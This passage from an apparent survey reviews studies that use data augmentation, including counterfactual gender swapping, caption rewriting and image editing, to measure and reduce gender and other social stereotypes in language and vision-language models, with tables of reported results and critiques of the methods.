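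An enrichment program also adds whatever detail its models suggest, while an image generator given a full caption has to draw the people and objects it mentions. Roos and colleagues cite earlier findings that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent gender amplification comes from comparing short prompts with the detailed captions it was trained on. Chen and colleagues used complete captions, which may be why they found less of a problem than tests with prompts like "a photo of a lawyer" would suggest.

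The two experiments differ in the captioner as well as the data, so the strongest test would be to train the same captioner on all four combinations of real or generated images with human or enriched captions. More generally, *Position* (2026) notes a lack of studies that connect imbalances in training data to model bias across the whole pipeline.

In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six multimodal models a few captioned images in the prompt, rather than training on them, and asked the models to caption a new image. Replacing the real example images with generated ones while keeping the captions narrowed the gap in gender errors for most models. As with Chen and colleagues, generated images did not necessarily make the bias worse when the text stayed the same. But Xiang and colleagues counted captions without gender words as correct,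 so some of the improvement could come from models writing "person" instead of a gender word.

Text without gender words can still lead to skewed images. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA describe the emotion or activity of a person in a photograph and an image generator draw a new picture from the description. The people in the new pictures tended to be younger, and in the emotion tests they more often looked like women. LLaVA also supplied the age and gender labels, so its errors may have affected the size of the measured shift. Nearly all the descriptions used neutral words such as "person", so checking them for gendered language would not have revealed the problem.

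## Experiments that use augmentation to reduce stereotypes

Developers can also use augmentation to weaken stereotypes. The most common method is counterfactual augmentation, which Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, define for a dataset $D$ of texts $x$ with labels $y$. If $c$ is a function that swaps the words for one group with those for another, the new training set is

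$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x,y) \in D\}$$

The label stays the same in both copies, so the group words no longer help to predict it.

### Swapping one sentence

Take the sentence "Maria is a nurse, and her manager thanked her." A program that swaps its gender has to:

1. Find the gendered words, here "Maria" and both uses of "her".
2. Look up a counterpart for each word in a list of pairs.
3. Choose between two counterparts for "her". A part-of-speech tagger separates "her manager", which becomes "his manager", from "thanked her", which becomes "thanked him".
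4. Replace the name.
5. Correct any other words that have to agree with the new gender. In this English sentence there are none.

The result is "Daniel is a nurse, and his manager thanked him."

Names are the biggest difficulty in swapping gendered words. Lu and colleagues left unchanged any gendered word that referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth would not become King Elizabeth. Their program would therefore add an unchanged copy of the sentence about Maria to the training data, and the link between women and nursing would remain.

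Swapping words from a list can also produce nonsense. The list Lu and colleagues used pairs "bachelor" with "spinster". *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example from Bias in Bios in which "Amy received her Bachelor of Science" becomes "Frank received his Spinster of Science". In another example, the program changed "he" to "she" but left the name "Mark" unchanged.

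The same paper's alternative, a model that writes the swapped text, avoided both mistakes, but it turned Amy's Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing for Frank. That error is harder to notice than "Spinster of Science" and may do more damage, because it gives the man a higher degree than the woman in an otherwise matching biography.

### Effects on pronoun resolution

Lu and colleagues tested swapping on systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They compared the score $s$ for linking an occupation $o$ to "he" and to "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late", then averaged the gaps over all occupations:

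$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} \Big| \text{mean}_t \big( s(t,o,\text{he}) - s(t,o,\text{she}) \big) \Big|$$

where $t$ is a sentence template. Adding swapped text reduced the bias from 3.00 to 1.03 in one system and from 2.95 to 0.93 in another, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. In a small language model, swapping every gendered word reduced a similar score by 85%, compared with 46% when the program left named people alone. These scores are a fairly easy test, since the researchers made the test pairs with the same kind of swap as the training data.

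Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, counted correct answers instead. Each sentence in their test, WinoBias, mentions two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences the correct answer fits a gender stereotype, and in the other half it contradicts one. To avoid the problem with names, they replaced them with codes such as "E1" before swapping. These are F1 scores for a neural system on the harder type of sentence, along with its score on OntoNotes, a general test:

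| Training | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts it | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 76.0 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Names hidden | 73.5 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| Names hidden, swapped copies added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Names hidden, debiased word vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 66.5 |
| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |

Swapping and removing the gender component from word vectors each eliminated most of the gap, but only the two together closed it almost completely. The system did not get much better overall, because it lost about as many points on the stereotyped sentences as it gained on the others. It had been getting some of the stereotyped sentences right by relying on the stereotype.

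### Names, grammatical gender and learned rewriters

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) also swapped names. It paired the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender in US Social Security records by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. Frequency matters because if every "James" became the rare name "Sybil", then "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts typical of men. The strength of the gender association matters because if "Taylor", which men and women share, became "John", many of the people renamed would already have been men.

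They also swapped each document with a probability of one half instead of adding a copy, which keeps the dataset the same size. They trained word vectors on news text and on Wikipedia and measured how strongly the vectors linked men with maths and women with art. In the news text, the effect size fell from 1.32 to 0.96 when the program left named people alone, and to −0.19 when it swapped their names. On Wikipedia, it fell only from 1.64 to 1.45 without name swapping and 1.05 with it. For careers and family, name swapping reduced the effect size in the news text only from 1.74 to 1.45. This is disappointing because that test uses first names to represent gender, so name swapping ought to have helped most there.

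In languages with grammatical gender, changing a noun's gender also requires changing the words that agree with it. In Spanish, "una enfermera cansada" (a tired nurse) becomes "un enfermero cansado". Zmigrod and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, point out that simple swaps produce ungrammatical sentences in such languages. Their method analyses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must agree with it and generates their new forms. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 in four languages without making the text less grammatical.

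Translation data is even harder to augment, because a program has to change the same person's gender in both languages. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoids this by swapping the gender in the English sentence and having an existing translation model translate the result. If that model translates "doctor" as a man even when the English sentence describes a woman, the augmented data will still contain the stereotype.

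Qian and colleagues replaced the word list with a trained model in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022). They collected 98,000 texts in which people had changed the demographic group, and trained a model to make such changes. They used its output to pretrain FairBERTa, a language model that they report is fairer and no worse at downstream tasks. One of their measures, the fairscore, is how much a classifier's predictions change when the same rewriter alters the test data. If the rewriter never changes a certain kind of cue, training on its output won't address bias tied to that cue, and the fairscore won't measure it.

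### Making captions stereotyped on purpose

LIBRA, a method from Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, relies on the tendency of language models to fill blanks with stereotypes. It makes human captions more stereotyped, then trains a second model to restore the originals. The model that fills the blanks is T5, which can replace masked words as BERT does but generates its output as new text. LIBRA alters captions in two ways:

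- **Changing the context.** The program masks 15% of a caption's words, leaving the gender words visible, and T5 fills the gaps. A classifier then tries to guess the gender with the gender words hidden. The program keeps the new caption only if the probability of the correct gender has risen by more than 0.2.
- **Changing the gender.** If the classifier guesses wrongly from the rest of the caption, for example because a woman is wearing a tie, the program swaps the gender word to fit the guess.

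Some captions go through both steps. For example, the original caption describes a woman in the water trying to grab a frisbee, while the altered one has a man in the air. The restoring model receives the photograph and the altered caption, with a fifth of its words masked, and learns to write the human caption. Developers can then use this model to correct any captioner's output without retraining the captioner.

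Hirota and colleagues tested it on nine captioners, including Anderson and colleagues' model (UpDn), which uses the bottom-up detector. These are the results before and after correction for four of them. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches the image:

| Captioner | Leakage | Gender error | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 → −0.3 | 23.6 → 5.7 | 58.3 → 72.0 | 65.2 → 71.7 |
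| UpDn | 4.7 → 1.5 | 5.6 → 4.5 | 115.1 → 110.1 | 73.8 → 74.6 |
| OSCAR | 2.4 → 0.3 | 3.0 → 4.6 | 119.8 → 113.1 | 75.8 → 75.7 |
| GRIT | 3.1 → 0.7 | 3.5 → 4.1 | 123.3 → 116.8 | 76.2 → 75.9 |

Leakage fell for all nine captioners, and gender error fell for all except OSCAR and GRIT, which already had the fewest errors. NIC, the weakest captioner, improved on every metric, probably because the restoring model processes the photograph again and is a better captioner than NIC.

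CIDEr fell for six of the nine. Hirota and colleagues argue that this partly reflects the gendered habits of the people who wrote the reference captions. In their example, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing" in a caption about a man in front of a truck, though COCO's captioners use "posing" more for women. The new caption may be accurate, but there was nothing wrong with "standing". So LIBRA can lower the leakage score by choosing less typical words as well as by removing false ones.

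To test whether the stereotyped captions were necessary, the researchers trained another restoring model as a control, using captions with random T5 edits. For UpDn, this lowered leakage to 2.2, most of the way to LIBRA's 1.5, but gender error rose slightly to 5.9. For OSCAR, it lowered leakage only to 2.0. Much of the benefit for UpDn therefore came from learning to correct captions in general, while OSCAR needed the stereotyped examples.

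### Separating attributes from objects

Captions often leave out details that people take for granted, so a model may learn to connect an object with its most common attribute. In *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) try to break these links with a method called BiAug. ChatGPT suggests objects that a caption's scene might contain, and a detector checks which are in the image. ChatGPT then writes contrasting descriptions of an object, such as "a blue boat" and "a red boat", and an image model redraws the object to match each one.

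The researchers trained CLIP on up to 300,000 captioned images plus the new examples from BiAug. With the full set, CLIP ranked the right COCO image first for 35.6% of captions, compared with 34.6% after training on the original images alone. On a separate test of whether CLIP matches attributes to the right objects, BiAug did better than ordinary training when the researchers removed objects that the detector had found with low confidence, and worse when they didn't.

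BiAug mainly varies colour, shape and material, and Wu and colleagues did not test it for social stereotypes. The same approach could pair "young" and "old" equally often with women and men. Age would be harder to vary than colour, because an image model can repaint a boat without changing anything else, but making a face older may also change its expression, hair or apparent gender.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) edits age and gender. Its program first searches for attributes that are associated with each class in the training data. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, and the program finds those that are more common in one class than in the others. From these, it picks the keyword with the highest mutual information with the class. In a set of faces where the young people were women and the old people were men, it correctly picked "woman" for the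 young class and "man" for the old one. Without the mutual-information step, it picked "snacks" and "brazil", rare words that happened to occur in only one class.

An image editor then follows instructions such as turning a young person into a young man. It also makes some of the young women old, and the program adds the edited images to the originals. In the hardest test, the original training data contained no young men or old women. A classifier trained on that data judged the age of people in these two groups correctly only 38.0% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the edited images raised this accuracy to 62.5%, while accuracy on young women and old men fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%.

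A random sample of the new set, cut to the original size, worked almost as well as the full set, so the improvement did not come from having more data. When Seo and colleagues instead generated completely new images from descriptions of the edited ones, average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 62.0%, below the result with no augmentation. They suggest that the generated images differed from the originals in pose, camera angle and other details that are hard to put into words. Even with editing, a 36-point gap remained between the two groups of faces, so the classifier still relied heavily on gender.

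### Balanced counts and remaining cues

An objection to all these methods is that equal numbers of men and women with each label do not make the examples equal in other ways. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this by removing images from COCO and imSitu until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. They then trained models to predict the objects or activities, and measured how accurately a second classifier could guess a person's gender from those predictions. To calculate amplification, they subtracted its accuracy on true labels with enough random errors to make them as inaccurate as the model:

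| Training data | Gender guessed from true labels | From model's predictions | From true labels with random errors | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled parts of the images are responsible. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children appear in many cooking scenes and more often with women than with men. A model that uses the children as a clue will predict cooking too often for women.

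The amplification figures probably overstate the problem. The second classifier received the model's exact scores for every label, but only yes-or-no values for the true labels, and exact scores can contain more information about gender. Balancing also helped somewhat on COCO, where accuracy at guessing gender from the model's predictions fell by 7 points, although the balanced set had only about a quarter of the images. On imSitu, accuracy fell by 2 points.

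Counterfactual augmentation offers a partial answer to the objection, because it keeps the rest of each example. If $g$ and $g'$ are the two genders and $r$ is everything else in an example, a perfect swap gives

$$N(g, r) = N(g', r) \quad \text{for every } r$$

where $N$ counts the examples. Every cooking scene with children now has one version with a woman and one with a man, even though nobody labelled the children. Removing images, as Wang and colleagues did, balances only the labels.

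Even a perfect swap would leave the link between children and cooking. If women appear with children more often than men do in the photographs that the model later labels, the model will still predict cooking too often for women. Real swaps are also imperfect. After Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped names and gendered words in Wikipedia, a classifier could still predict with 88.9% accuracy, from a word's vector, whether the word had originally leaned male or female.

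Wang and colleagues tried to remove the cues inside the model instead. They trained it to do its task while making it hard for another network to recover gender from its internal features. This reduced amplification by 53–67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The method does not require anyone to list the cues in advance.

### Side effects on other groups

Changing text about one group might also alter a model's stereotypes about others. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested three changes to English Wikipedia: removing sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotypes about a group, removing every sentence that mentioned the group, and swapping groups. They trained TinyBERT, a small masked language model, and GPT-2 on the altered text, either from scratch or as further training. These are StereoSet scores for models trained from scratch, before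 and after gender swapping, where 50 is neutral:

| Group | TinyBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.5 → 49.6 | 56.3 → 52.9 |
| Men | 51.8 → 49.6 | 57.0 → 55.4 |
| Black people | 53.2 → 54.5 | 55.6 → 55.4 |
| White people | 53.4 → 55.8 | 54.1 → 53.9 |
| Christians | 60.2 → 57.8 | 60.3 → 59.1 |
| Muslims | 64.3 → 64.4 | 56.0 → 55.6 |

Gender swapping made TinyBERT's race scores worse but improved all six of GPT-2's scores. When TinyBERT was only trained further on the full swapped text, rather than from scratch, its race scores improved too. CrowS-Pairs gave different results for the TinyBERT trained from scratch. The model's religion score rose from 46.7% to 63.8%, while its gender score fell from 51.2% to 44.3%, below the neutral 50%.

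The researchers also further trained the much larger Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text from which they had removed all sentences mentioning women. Its stereotype score fell from 70.7 to 66.3 for women and from 59.5 to 55.5 for Muslims, but rose from 64.1 to 65.4 for Black people and from 69.8 to 71.0 for Christians.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the side effects are common and hard to predict. However, they used a single random seed and ran no significance tests, so many of the smaller changes could be ordinary variation between training runs, which would explain the irregular pattern equally well. Removing every mention of a group may also produce a neutral score because the model has learned too little about that group, as in the Konkani tests. The results are a good reason to test groups that an edit was not meant to affect, but they do not establish that gender swapping usually harms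 those groups.

### When augmentation is likely to help

Augmentation works best when developers know which link is skewed. The pronoun studies started from a known link between gender and occupation, and BiasEdit had to identify a skewed link before editing. No one appears to have published an audit of the bottom-up detector's attribute words, so developers don't know which of their links, if any, are skewed.

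The edit should also change the group and nothing else that matters to the task. This is especially difficult for captions. If "a woman repairing a bicycle" becomes "a man repairing a bicycle", the photograph still shows a woman, so a captioner trained on the pair would learn to make gender errors. Developers can edit the photograph as well or, as LIBRA does, use the false caption only as input and the human caption as the correct answer.

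Finally, the developer should measure the result on the downstream task, using test data that the editing program did not make. For a captioner, for example, the developer could check the captions for gender words, invented objects and adjectives, using real photographs of people who fit the stereotype and people who do not. Comparing it with a captioner trained on the same number of randomly edited examples would show whether the gain came from weakening the stereotype or just from the extra training data.
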